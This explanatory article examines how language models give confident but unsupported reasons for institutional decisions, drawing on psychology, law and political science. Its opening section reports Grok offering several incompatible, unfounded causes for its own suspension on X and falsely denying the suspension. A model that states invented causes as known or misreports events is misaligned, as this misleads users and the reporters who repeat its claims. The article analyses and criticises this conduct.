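# Confabulated explanations for why real institutions made their decisions

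## What is a confabulated explanation of an institution's decision?

A confabulated explanation of an institution's decision is a plausible reason that a language model presents as known, without evidence that it influenced the people who decided. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. People ask them why a court ruled as it did, why a ministry dropped a plan or why a company closed an account. Sometimes the answer is in records that anyone can check, such as minutes, judgments, transcripts, votes, letters and testimony. When no record exists, or none is public, the model may still give a fluent answer.

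On 11 August 2025 the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and that replies to users publicly on X. The suspension lasted less than thirty minutes, according to users cited by Gizmodo (2025). Visitors to the account page found only X's standard notice that it suspends accounts which violate its rules, as Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended* recorded. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened. Its replies included these:

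- The suspension followed posts stating that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. One version, which BOOM (2025) quoted, blamed "pro-Israel users" for flagging them.
- The cause was unspecified "inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed.
- A glitch had produced the offending posts, or "earlier incidents in July" had contributed. Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, collected both.
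- Users had flagged incorrect answers to X.
- A July update had loosened Grok's filters, and its blunter replies on Gaza had then triggered hate-speech flags. Grok gave this account to a reporter from the news agency AFP, whose story *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* also lists the flagged answers.
- There had been no suspension, and screenshots of it were fabricated.

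The denial is a factual hallucination, a false statement about what exists or happened. The other replies are a different kind of error, because they describe a real event and attach a cause to it.

X gave no official explanation. Musk, replying to the Gaza version, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok had no actual knowledge of the reason, according to Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk's Leadership of AI*. He did not say what the error was, and as the owner of both companies he had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, so his remark does not rule out the Gaza posts as the cause. Al-Sibai could not find the original post that supposedly led to the suspension. Some of Grok's reasons could be true together, since a glitch might well produce posts that break a hate-speech rule. But a user who read that X had punished a well-sourced political statement and a user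 who read about a technical bug got incompatible accounts of the same decision. Nobody outside the company can tell from what X and Musk published which account was right, if either was. The episode is also a single case that journalists pieced together from posts, so it does not show how often Grok or any other model makes this error.

Some news outlets reported claims from Grok's replies as fact. South China Morning Post's *Musk's Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza 'genocide' claims* carried AFP's story under a subheading that presents the loosened filters as fact. The New Arab's headline, *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide*, presents the Gaza posts as the reason for the suspension. Gizmodo attributed the phrase "inappropriate posts" to X, but the only post it reproduces with those words is Grok's.

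One reply began better, with an abstention, which is a model's statement that it doesn't have the answer or that the record doesn't contain it. When The Hill asked about the suspension for *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025), Grok answered that the reason "remains unclear" because neither X nor xAI had issued a statement. But it then repeated the Gaza story as something "Grok itself claimed" and added that the posts had been flagged under X's hateful-conduct rules.

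An incident six months earlier shows the kind of evidence a model could have had. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt (the standing text that a developer places before every conversation) told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said publicly that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation. This is a stated reason, meaning one that the institution itself gives. It may differ from the motive, which is what actually moved the people involved, but a chatbot that repeats it and credits it to Babuschkin is reporting something a reader can look up.

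### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text. Given a prompt, the model then estimates which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next, the software picks one of the leading candidates and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the pick may stray from the likeliest token, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Human trainers also rate sample outputs, and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. Scientific American's opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes roughly this process and stresses that nothing in it checks whether the text is true. That is too strong for current systems, since developers now also reward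 models for answers that a program can verify, such as those in mathematics and coding, but a program can't verify an answer about why a company's staff suspended an account in this way.

Without web search, a model has only the prompt and what it learned in training. If that training ended before 11 August 2025, the training data could include a lot about why platforms generally suspend accounts, such as hate speech, mass reporting and technical faults, but nothing about that day's suspension. Grok's replies were a lot like these general reasons.

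With web search, a surrounding program runs queries and copies the passages it finds into the prompt, and the model predicts its answer from all of that text. This helps if one of the passages states the reason for the decision. Otherwise, the model has more detail about the event but still no evidence about its cause, and it produces an answer anyway. Search can also return a chatbot's own earlier output. The reply to The Hill, which refers in the third person to what Grok had "claimed in now-deleted posts", looks like an example, though xAI has not said what text was in the model's prompt.

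### Where the word comes from

"Confabulation", from the Latin *fabula*, a story, began as a medical term. Korsakoff used it to describe patients with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dreamlike confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Berlyne later observed that questioning could bring on the gap-filling kind, which Kopelman named "provoked" confabulation. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this history. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who had been married for thirty years but said it was four months. Asked how he could then have four children, he replied that they were adopted. He gave whatever answer would fit his first one, without meaning to deceive.

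The best-known experimental case involves a split-brain patient, whose surgeons had cut the fibers joining the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. Experimenters showed a chicken claw to the patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right hemisphere. When asked to point to matching cards, the patient chose a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the hand that the right hemisphere controls. The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, and when asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. More recent work, including *Visual integration across fixation*, finds that the hemispheres are less separate than the classic account suggested, but the patient still made up the reason for choosing the shovel.

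Healthy people do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The passersby preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the interviewers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices using a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than any memory of the process.

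Another of their experiments bears more closely on language models. Some students read an extract from a novel that included a particular passage, and reported that the passage had heightened the emotional effect. But their reactions did not detectably differ from those of students who read the extract without it. When the second group was asked to guess what the passage would have done, they gave almost exactly the same wrong answer. So an outsider could have produced the readers' reports about themselves from common assumptions alone. A language model asked about a committee is always such an outsider, and it has absorbed more common assumptions than any student.

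*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the stocking study confuses the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and so faults introspection for missing causes it was never directed at. Bortolotti suggests that some shoppers may have heard "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify the choice, and offered a good reason without claiming that it had moved them. A question about why a ministry made a decision is ambiguous in the same way.

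A confabulated explanation can be true. Bortolotti prefers definitions based on missing evidence, because a person with no access to the relevant facts can still be right by accident. She quotes Coltheart and Turner, who say that a person confabulates by answering a question, with no intent to deceive, when the honest reply was "I don't know". Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, agrees that a confabulation can be true but argues that the fault, for memory at least, is a missing causal link to the past event rather than poor grounds. On either view, Musk was right to complain that Grok did not *know*, because its Gaza story could be correct and still be a confabulation, as long as nothing available to the model connected those posts to X's decision.

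Writers on chatbots were using the word by 2023, when Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, used "hallucinate or confabulate" for making things up in general. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) say some people prefer it to "hallucination" because it does not suggest that software perceives anything, is gentler toward people with mental illness, and signals an absence of malice. They also found that replies labeled as hallucinations scored higher than accurate ones on a measure of story-likeness. In one collection of dialogues, where people had written the replies, hallucinated replies averaged 0.62 and accurate ones 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, where ChatGPT had produced the hallucinated replies, the averages were 0.66 and 0.64. Both collections contain general conversation and do not focus on reasons for decisions.

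Sui and colleagues concede that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are both human analogies from psychiatry. The Scientific American article argues that "hallucination" encourages people to see a mind in the program and can shift blame away from the people who build and use it. It proposes "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The same objection applies to "confabulation", because Henry believed his answer and there is no need to assume that Grok believed anything. The term is still useful if it means only that the model's text stated a cause when the model had no evidence that the cause affected the decision. Responsibility then stays with the developer, the company that deploys the model and the person who passes the answer on.

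Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested a model's explanations on tasks where they could be checked automatically. In the first task, the model chose settings to make a program run faster and explained why each should work. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its stated reasons matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In the second, tuning the training of a neural network, the model could observe the relevant quantities directly. Its explanations were correct 90% of the time, although its choices helped in only 60% of cases. Neither task involved institutions, and Chacón Sartori warns against generalizing from two domains. The results do suggest that an explanation can be equally coherent whether or not the model could observe the cause, so coherence is a poor guide to whether the explanation is correct.

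### Predicting a decision, giving a rationale, explaining it

If a reason can sound right, and even be right, without being known, what must a model get right before we credit it with an explanation? Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three achievements that are easy to confuse.

| Achievement | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
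|---|---|---|
| Predicting a decision | The model's forecasts match choices it has not seen | Why people made those choices |
| Generating a rationale | Readers or experts find the account coherent and plausible | Whether the account tracks the source of the decision |
| Explaining a decision | Evidence ties the account to a specified cause or process and separates it from accounts that merely sound right | Any case beyond those tested |

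A system can succeed at the weaker tasks without succeeding at the strongest one. It might forecast choices from statistical regularities and attach a persuasive story to each forecast. It would then seem to explain the choices without tracking how they came about. Wang's position paper reports no new experiment. Its main example is people choosing between gambles, where a model may give "loss aversion" as the reason with nothing to distinguish it from a general dislike of risk.

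Wang writes about human decisions in general and mentions policy decisions only in passing, so applying the scheme to institutions is an extension. It carries over fairly well to the suspension of Grok. A model could have predicted the suspension from the account's recent posts. It could have produced a rationale, a coherent account that would make sense of the decision whether or not that reasoning led to it, by showing how the posts fell under X's hateful-conduct rule. Explaining the suspension would take information from inside X, such as a moderation log or a statement from whoever suspended the account. The scheme fits bodies that decide by vote less well, because Wang's candidate causes are mostly features of one person's thinking, and a committee's members may not share a reason.

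Wang considers the reply that an account counts as an explanation if it helps a user understand or contest a decision. He accepts that such accounts are useful but denies that their usefulness shows they are true of the decision. The second point seems especially hard to dispute for institutions. Someone given an invented reason for a refused permit may spend the whole appeal rebutting a ground that the office never relied on.

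### What the term leaves out

A guess that a model marks as a guess is not a confabulated explanation. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". AFP reported that when the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. That may have been unfair to Musk, but the words "most likely" marked the answer as a guess. Answers that hedge only some of their claims are common enough to need care. One of Grok's August replies suggested that its posts had been flagged "likely due to mass reporting", which hedges the reason for the flagging but presents the main claim, that the posts caused the suspension, as fact.

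Deliberate propaganda is not confabulation either. If officials have a model write that a rival government acted from a motive they know to be false, the officials are deceiving people, even if the sentence matches a confabulated one word for word. Bortolotti notes that a person who reports what they know to be untrue is lying, not confabulating.

The term also doesn't cover a model's account of its own reasoning. Researchers study whether the steps a model writes out reflect the computation that produced its answer, and Wang points out that the steps could reflect it completely while the model was still wrong about why some person decided as they did. Grok's replies make this distinction harder to see because they are in the first person. "My account was suspended after I stated…" reads like testimony from a participant, but X made the decision, and the model had no information about it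 beyond whatever text reached its prompt.

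## What would make an explanation of an institution's decision true?

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would include a question about citizenship. Someone who asks why he did this could want the reason Ross gave, the arguments officials put on record while deciding, the motives behind the decision, or the outside conditions that made it likely. Each kind of answer has to pass a different test.

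| What "why" asks for | An answer is true if | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason | The institution gave this reason | The judgment, memo or letter announcing the decision |
| The recorded arguments | Someone made this argument during the deliberation | Minutes, transcripts, drafts, emails |
| The motives | This consideration moved the people whose votes or signatures made the decision | Private letters, testimony, the sequence of events |
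| The outside conditions | The decision would have been less likely without this condition | Comparison with other times or similar institutions |

Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists worked on these distinctions long before chatbots existed. Their work helps establish what a model's answer would have to match to be true, though it doesn't measure how often models invent reasons.

### One decision, four answers

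Ross's stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested citizenship data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in voting. He testified to Congress that he had acted "solely" on that request, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

The recorded arguments were mostly about how to collect citizenship data. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruling on whether Ross had acted lawfully, describes them in detail. The Census Bureau, the statistical agency inside his department, wanted to take the data from existing government records. It predicted that a census question would cut response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%. Ross replied that other causes could account for the lower response rates behind that prediction. He also pointed to gaps in the records. The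 Court noted that the Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without a question, compared with 13.8 million with one. These arguments explain why Ross preferred one way of collecting the data to another, but they reveal little about why he wanted it.

Other evidence suggests a different motive: apportionment, the division of House seats among the states. Kris Kobach, then Kansas's secretary of state, emailed Ross to urge him to add the citizenship question because undocumented immigrants "are still counted for congressional apportionment purposes" (House Oversight Committee, 2019). In 2022 the committee released drafts of an August 2017 memo by James Uthmeier, a political appointee and lawyer at Commerce. According to PBS's *Secret memo links census citizenship question to apportionment, oversight committee says*, an early draft noted that using citizenship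 data for apportionment was probably unconstitutional, but later drafts omitted this. Uthmeier also researched the Voting Rights Act as a possible reason for the question three months before the Justice Department made its request. This evidence makes apportionment a plausible motive, but the committee's Democratic majority had a political interest in finding it, and Kobach's email does not prove that his argument influenced Ross.

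In 2010 the government moved the citizenship question from the main census to a survey of a small sample of households, so nobody had detailed citizenship data for every neighborhood. Reason's *Census Citizenship Question Pushed for by GOP Gerrymanderer* reports that Thomas Hofeller, a Republican redistricting strategist, concluded in a 2015 study that drawing districts by eligible voters "would be advantageous to Republicans and non-Hispanic whites" but was unworkable without a census question. These outside conditions, the missing data and the partisan advantage, made it more likely that a Republican administration would add the question, whether or not Ross ever read the study. WRAL reports that Hofeller also urged Trump's transition team to consider adding it, which is a lead on motive as well.

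So "to help enforce the Voting Rights Act" is correct as the stated reason but doubtful as the motive. A model can have good evidence for one and word its answer as if it had evidence for the other. Ross's memo is enough evidence for a model to write "Ross said he wanted the data for voting-rights enforcement", but the model would need much more to leave out "said he".

### When the members have different reasons

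The census decision came down to one official's signature. Decisions by vote are harder, because there may be no single reason to find.

Suppose a library committee votes 3 to 2 to close a branch. One supporter thinks the branch costs too much, another thinks the building is unsafe, and the third thinks too few people use it. Each supporter rejects the other two reasons, and the two opponents reject all three. A motion stating that cost was a sufficient reason to close the branch would have failed 1 to 4, as would similar motions on safety and low use. "The committee closed the branch to save money" is therefore false as a statement of the committee's view.

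But cost did make a difference, because if the first supporter had not worried about money, the vote would have been 2 to 3 and the branch would have stayed open. The same is true of safety and demand, so each reason was necessary to the result even though none had a majority. If a fourth member had voted to close for a different reason, making the vote 4 to 1, removing any one reason would still have left a 3 to 2 majority for closing, and no single reason would have been necessary. In both cases, the accurate explanation lists how each member voted and why. It is less satisfying than "to save money", and a model that has only the vote count can't produce it.

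The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a broader version of this point in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). He drew on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences, to argue that a legislature has many intentions and no single one. Part of the problem is that majority preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose three members rank three options for the branch:

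- The first prefers closing it to shortening its hours, and shortening its hours to leaving it alone.
- The second prefers shortening its hours to leaving it alone, and leaving it alone to closing it.
- The third prefers leaving it alone to closing it, and closing it to shortening its hours.

Two of the three members prefer closing to shorter hours, two prefer shorter hours to no change, and two prefer no change to closing. If the chair first puts shorter hours against no change, shorter hours win and then lose to closing. If the chair first puts closing against shorter hours, closing wins and then loses to no change. When everyone votes sincerely, whichever option is introduced last wins. An explanation of the closure that mentions only the members' preferences would leave out the order of the votes, which determined the outcome.

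Many legal scholars doubt collective intent, and Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds this doubt in schools of thought that otherwise disagree about how to read statutes. But Shepsle's "they, not it" argument has critics. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that legislative intent is a fiction, but because Congress lacks a corporation's structure of delegation, not because individual intentions are hard to add up. If he is right, Shepsle's argument doesn't automatically apply to firms, where a board can authorize an executive to decide on the company's behalf. Nourse, in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, calls the standard objection "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups do act and decide, and that the meaning of their decisions lies in public evidence of how the legislature worked, so nobody has to imagine a collective mind.

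Members can also share a reason but disagree about the principles behind it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both support a speed limit because it prevents deaths. Likewise, all three supporters of the library closure might have accepted "the building needs repairs we can't justify" while disagreeing about what libraries are for. An explanation that gave only this shared reason would be true of all three. A model that added a theory, such as a belief in smaller government, would attribute to the group something its members had deliberately left open or had never discussed.

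### When the reasons and the result point in opposite directions

In the library case, a majority supports the result, but no single reason has majority support. The reverse can also happen, with a majority for each reason but not for the result. Suppose a court must order a defendant to pay damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached its terms.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the conduct breach its terms? | Must the defendant pay? |
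|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In this case, known as the doctrinal paradox, each judge is consistent but the majority's answers are not. Two judges find a contract, two find a breach, and two say the defendant owes nothing. If the judges vote on the outcome, the defendant wins. If they vote on each premise and apply the law to the results, he has to pay, although only Judge A believes he should. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) includes a version closer to the library case, in which two of three judges favor a retrial, one because of inadmissible evidence and the other because of a forced confession, and neither ground has a majority.

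The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When a group must judge two propositions and their conjunction, no rule for combining the members' judgments can at once handle every consistent set of individual views, always give a complete and consistent collective view, treat all members equally, and treat all propositions the same way. In *Group Agency* (2011), they conclude that to stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a judgment most of its members reject, as the court does when it votes on the premises. They argue that such a group can count as an agent with beliefs and goals of its own. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) are more cautious. They note that Pettit and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin both want to hold a community accountable as a whole for reasoned choice, and that paradoxical cases frustrate that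 aim.

This supports the reply to Shepsle that a procedure can give a group an official reason even when its members' private reasons differ. For example, judges can sign a joint opinion, and a committee can vote on a motion that includes its grounds. If the library motion had read "to close the branch because of its cost" and the same three members had passed it, cost would be the committee's official reason, whatever two of them privately thought. Bell argues that such public justifications deserve legal recognition because the legislature has proclaimed them, regardless of what they reveal about legislators' actual desires.

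A model can get an official reason right or wrong, but the official reason is weak evidence of motive because members who know the procedure can exploit it. Suppose the three judges vote on the premises and Judge B, who believes there was a contract but no breach, wants to prevent an award. If B votes honestly, the court orders the defendant to pay. If B instead votes that there was no contract, that premise fails 1 to 2 and the defendant owes nothing. The official reason is then "there was no contract", which only Judge C believes. A model would be correct to report this as the court's reason but wrong to add that most of the judges doubted the contract, and the published judgment would not reveal the mistake. The wording of the official reason also depends on who drafts it, and the drafter may now be a language model.

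### How courts handle the gap between reason and motive

American courts have to decide which reason counts, and their answer depends on the kind of institution and the legal question. They generally judge an administrative agency's decision only by the grounds the agency gave, a rule that comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had approved a plan to reorganize a utility holding company, but barred the company's managers from converting preferred stock they had bought during the process into stock of the new company. The Commission found no fraud but relied on court precedents about the duties of trustees. The Supreme Court held that those precedents did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway. The Court refused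 to consider this as a basis for upholding the order, which it would judge by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's reasons were clear enough and that the Court was only asking it to use more words. He had a point, because the Commission then recast its rationale and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). The same restriction on the same managers therefore has two official reasons, one from 1941 and one from after the first ruling. Neither judgment establishes which considerations actually led the commissioners to impose the restriction.

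Courts don't apply this rule to everyone. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds other than those Congress stated, and that an appeals court can affirm a judgment whose opinion gave the wrong reasons. This can mislead anyone who reads rulings for explanations, because a judgment may defend a statute with a good rationale that no legislator ever voiced. A model that gives that rationale as the reason Congress passed the law is presenting a justification as a cause.

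Sometimes the law does ask about motive. In the Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977), a nonprofit developer accused a Chicago suburb of refusing to rezone land for racially integrated housing because of race. The Court held that the developer had to prove a discriminatory purpose and listed some of the evidence from which a court could infer one:

- whether the decision weighs more heavily on one race
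- the historical background
- the sequence of events leading up to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the factors the body usually treats as important
- statements by members, minutes and reports from the time

In unusual cases members might also testify, though legal privilege often prevents it. The Court then applied the list. Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing, so the refusal arguably weighed more heavily on them. But the village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959, and the minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. The village had not asked its own planner for an opinion, which the Court found "curious", but nobody had shown what part the planner normally played. The developer lost because it failed to prove a racial motive, which is weaker than a finding that there was none.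 The minutes are also limited evidence of motive, because they record what members were willing to say in public.

The Court added a test for mixed motives. If the developer had shown that race was one factor, the village would have had to show that it would have made the same decision without it. As with the library committee, the question is whether the result would survive without one of its grounds. The Court also quoted an earlier ruling that removing even a "subordinate" purpose may change the consensus behind a statute, as it would have in the 3 to 2 vote.

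In the census case, the Supreme Court compared the stated reason with the history of the decision. Ross began taking steps toward a citizenship question about a week after entering office. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration-courts office to request the data, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and its letter requesting the data drew heavily on material from Commerce. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five on this point, concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to Commerce. He objected because the only reason Ross gave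 did not fit the evidence, not because Ross had unstated motives, which agencies often have.

Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, disagreed. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had additional reasons, which didn't prove that voting rights played no part. He noted that the acting head of the civil rights division had drafted the letter and that five other department lawyers had reviewed it. The majority's reading seems to me to rest on more than mere suspicion, given how long the search for a rationale went on before anyone mentioned voting rights.

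Even so, the Supreme Court majority never said what Ross's real reason was. The trial judge had found that he acted for reasons "unknown but unrelated to the VRA". Evidence can be good enough to reject one explanation without establishing another. A model that cites the ruling as a finding that Ross wanted to shift House seats would be adding a motive that the Court did not find, however plausible the later documents make it. This decision was documented in more than 12,000 pages of internal material, far more than most decisions by councils and companies leave.

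### Why a full record may not settle it

Historians can disagree even when the record is very large. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the crisis three times, using a different model each time.

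Graham Allison's rational-actor model treats the government as one person choosing the best means to an end. On this account, the 1962 blockade of Cuba was a middle course between doing nothing and attacking, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The organizational model explains decisions by the routines of government agencies. A dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over who would fly the spy plane delayed the discovery of the missiles, and the Air Force could not promise that a limited strike would destroy them all, which made a strike less attractive. The governmental-politics model treats the decision as the outcome of bargaining. Several advisers wanted an air strike, while Robert Kennedy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara helped build support for the blockade.

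These accounts conflict less than they appear to, and all three could be largely true. The rational-actor model gives a rationale for the blockade, the organizational model describes conditions that shaped the options, and the political model is closest to the motives of the people in the room. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in 1992 that Allison had also made his rational-actor model too simple, which exaggerates its contrast with the other two. Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow still kept all three models when they revised the book in 1999, with transcripts of Kennedy's secretly recorded meetings available.

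The disagreement about the Soviet side is harder to resolve, because scholars give rival answers to the same question about motive. Allison's first edition favored the view that Khrushchev wanted to reduce the American lead in long-range missiles, while the 1999 edition gave more weight to his plans for Berlin. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the main aim was to protect Cuba from invasion, though he added that the missiles would help even out the balance of power. If a model gives one of these as *the* reason, a reader would need to know whose account it is, because the motive is still disputed.

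The record can also mislead. As part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States secretly assured the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, obscured how explicit the deal had been, and in 1989 its editor, the former Kennedy adviser Theodore Sorensen, admitted that he had altered the account. A careful reader in 1970 could have cited a participant's own book to explain why the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and still have missed part of the reason.

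## How does an invented reason differ from an invented fact?

A reader who suspects a model invented a court case can search for it and find that it doesn't exist. Searching helps much less with an invented reason, because the decision, the date and the people involved may all be real.

The Bank of England's interest-rate decision of November 2025 has an unusually full record. On 6 November the Bank announced that its Monetary Policy Committee had voted 5–4 to hold Bank Rate, the UK's main interest rate, at 4%. The minority wanted a cut to 3.75%. The Bank's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025) contains the minutes and a paragraph from each of the nine members about their own vote. These paragraphs were part of a new format, as the Bank's governor, Bailey (2025), explained in *Opening Remarks*. Four of the five members who voted to hold, including Clare Lombardelli, Catherine Mann and Huw Pill,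 worried that inflation would persist. Bailey, the fifth, thought the risks had become more balanced but wanted more evidence before cutting. The committee cut the rate to 3.75% at its next meeting, according to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025).

Outsiders had their own explanations. Mel Stride, the opposition's finance spokesman, said rates were staying high because the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, lacked "a plan or a backbone" (BBC, 2025). Several commentators thought the Bank was waiting for Reeves's Budget on 26 November.

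A model asked about the decision could make at least six errors. The wrong answers in this table are hypothetical.

| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision never happened | "The Bank cut its rate to 3.75% in November 2025 because inflation had peaked." | The vote. The committee held in November and cut in December. |
| The reason contradicts the record | "The Bank held because it thought inflation had yet to peak." | The minutes, in which the committee judged that inflation had peaked. |
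| The record is silent | "The Bank held because it wanted to see the Budget first." | No document refutes it. A reader can only check the minutes, find nothing about the Budget except its date, and ask for a source. |
| A critic's theory becomes the institution's reason | "The Bank explained that it held because the Chancellor had no plan." | The origin of the claim, which is Stride and not the Bank. |
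| One member's reason becomes the whole body's | "The committee held because reversing a cut later would hurt its credibility." | The members' paragraphs. Only Lombardelli gave this reason. |
| A contributing factor becomes the sole cause | "The Bank held purely because households expected high inflation." | The majority's other reasons, and Bailey's view that these expectations might have a limited effect. |

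A model can also give a real reason for the wrong decision. The committee cut Bank Rate to 4% in August 2025, held it there that November, and raised it to 4% in November 2026. The 2026 increase passed by 8–1 and was the first since 2023, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*. If a model explained the 2025 hold with the reasons for the 2026 rise, the committee, the month and the rate would all match, and a reader could spot the mistake only from the year.

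Even good reporting can make it unclear whose reasons decided a vote. The BBC described Bailey as holding the casting vote. He was probably the member of the majority closest to switching, but the majority needed all five of its votes, just as the library committee's majority needed all three in its 3 to 2 vote.

### Why a search can miss an invented reason

Suppose a model writes that the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted 5–4 on 5 November 2025 to hold Bank Rate at 4% because it wanted to see the Budget first, and links to the minutes. A reader can confirm the date, the vote, the rate and the link in about a minute. Only the stated reason lacks support, but the accurate details around it make it look checked too.

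Legal databases try to include every reported case, so a case that is missing from them probably doesn't exist. Nobody keeps a comparable list of everything that influenced nine committee members. Their paragraphs don't mention the Budget theory, which counts against it, but not decisively, because central bankers have good reason to avoid commenting on government plans. According to the BBC, Bailey declined to speculate about the Budget at the press conference and stressed that the Bank relies on announced policies. He might have said this whether he had ignored the Budget or preferred not to discuss it.

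Commentators stated the theory with varying confidence. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, wrote in *Budget a notable obstacle to next rate cut following November hold* (2025) that rate-setters "likely" wanted to see the outcome of the Budget. The business group CBI (2025) made the same claim without "likely". A BBC reporter wrote that the majority thought it best to wait, particularly until after the Budget. Conway (2025), in *Were it not for the upcoming budget*, went further and concluded that the Bank would have cut rates if the Budget had not been a few weeks away. Neither he nor the BBC reporter quoted a committee member giving this reason. A model with web search could find all four accounts and wrongly treat the repetition as corroboration.

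The theory may still be right. Bailey wrote that he wanted to see whether "upcoming economic developments this year" would confirm that inflation was easing, and the Budget could be one of them. Even if he alone was waiting for the Budget, that would have been enough to prevent a cut. The December cut came after both the Budget and several weeks of new economic data, so it doesn't show whether the theory is right.

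Testimony can sometimes test a guess like this. Mann had written that administered prices, mostly set by governments or regulators, "could jump again". At a hearing on 9 December, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Bobby Dean said he assumed this might allude to the Budget. Mann explained that many of these prices change every April. She included private-sector prices, such as insurance and telecommunications, which tend to follow underlying inflation. Dean's guess was reasonable, and he presented it as a guess. A model that stated it as Mann's reason could have cited her real paragraph, and a reader who opened the link would have found the words about prices.

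### Unsupported claims and false claims

The Budget theory is unsupported, but nobody has shown that it is false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise. A reference text *R* can fail to support a claim *c* (*R* ⊭ *c*) without contradicting it (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*). A test of *faithfulness* marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains a claim that *R* does not support. A test of *factual correctness* marks the answer only if one of its claims contradicts *R* or is specific, checkable and untrue.

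Valjakka and colleagues collected answers to 300 general-knowledge questions from each of three small models. A human annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven language models judged the same answers under different instructions. When instructed to mark unsupported claims, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 300 answers from one model and missed no false ones. When instructed to mark false claims, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags on the same answers fell only from 28 to 24, so the effect depends heavily on the judge. The questions had short reference answers and did not ask why institutions made decisions.

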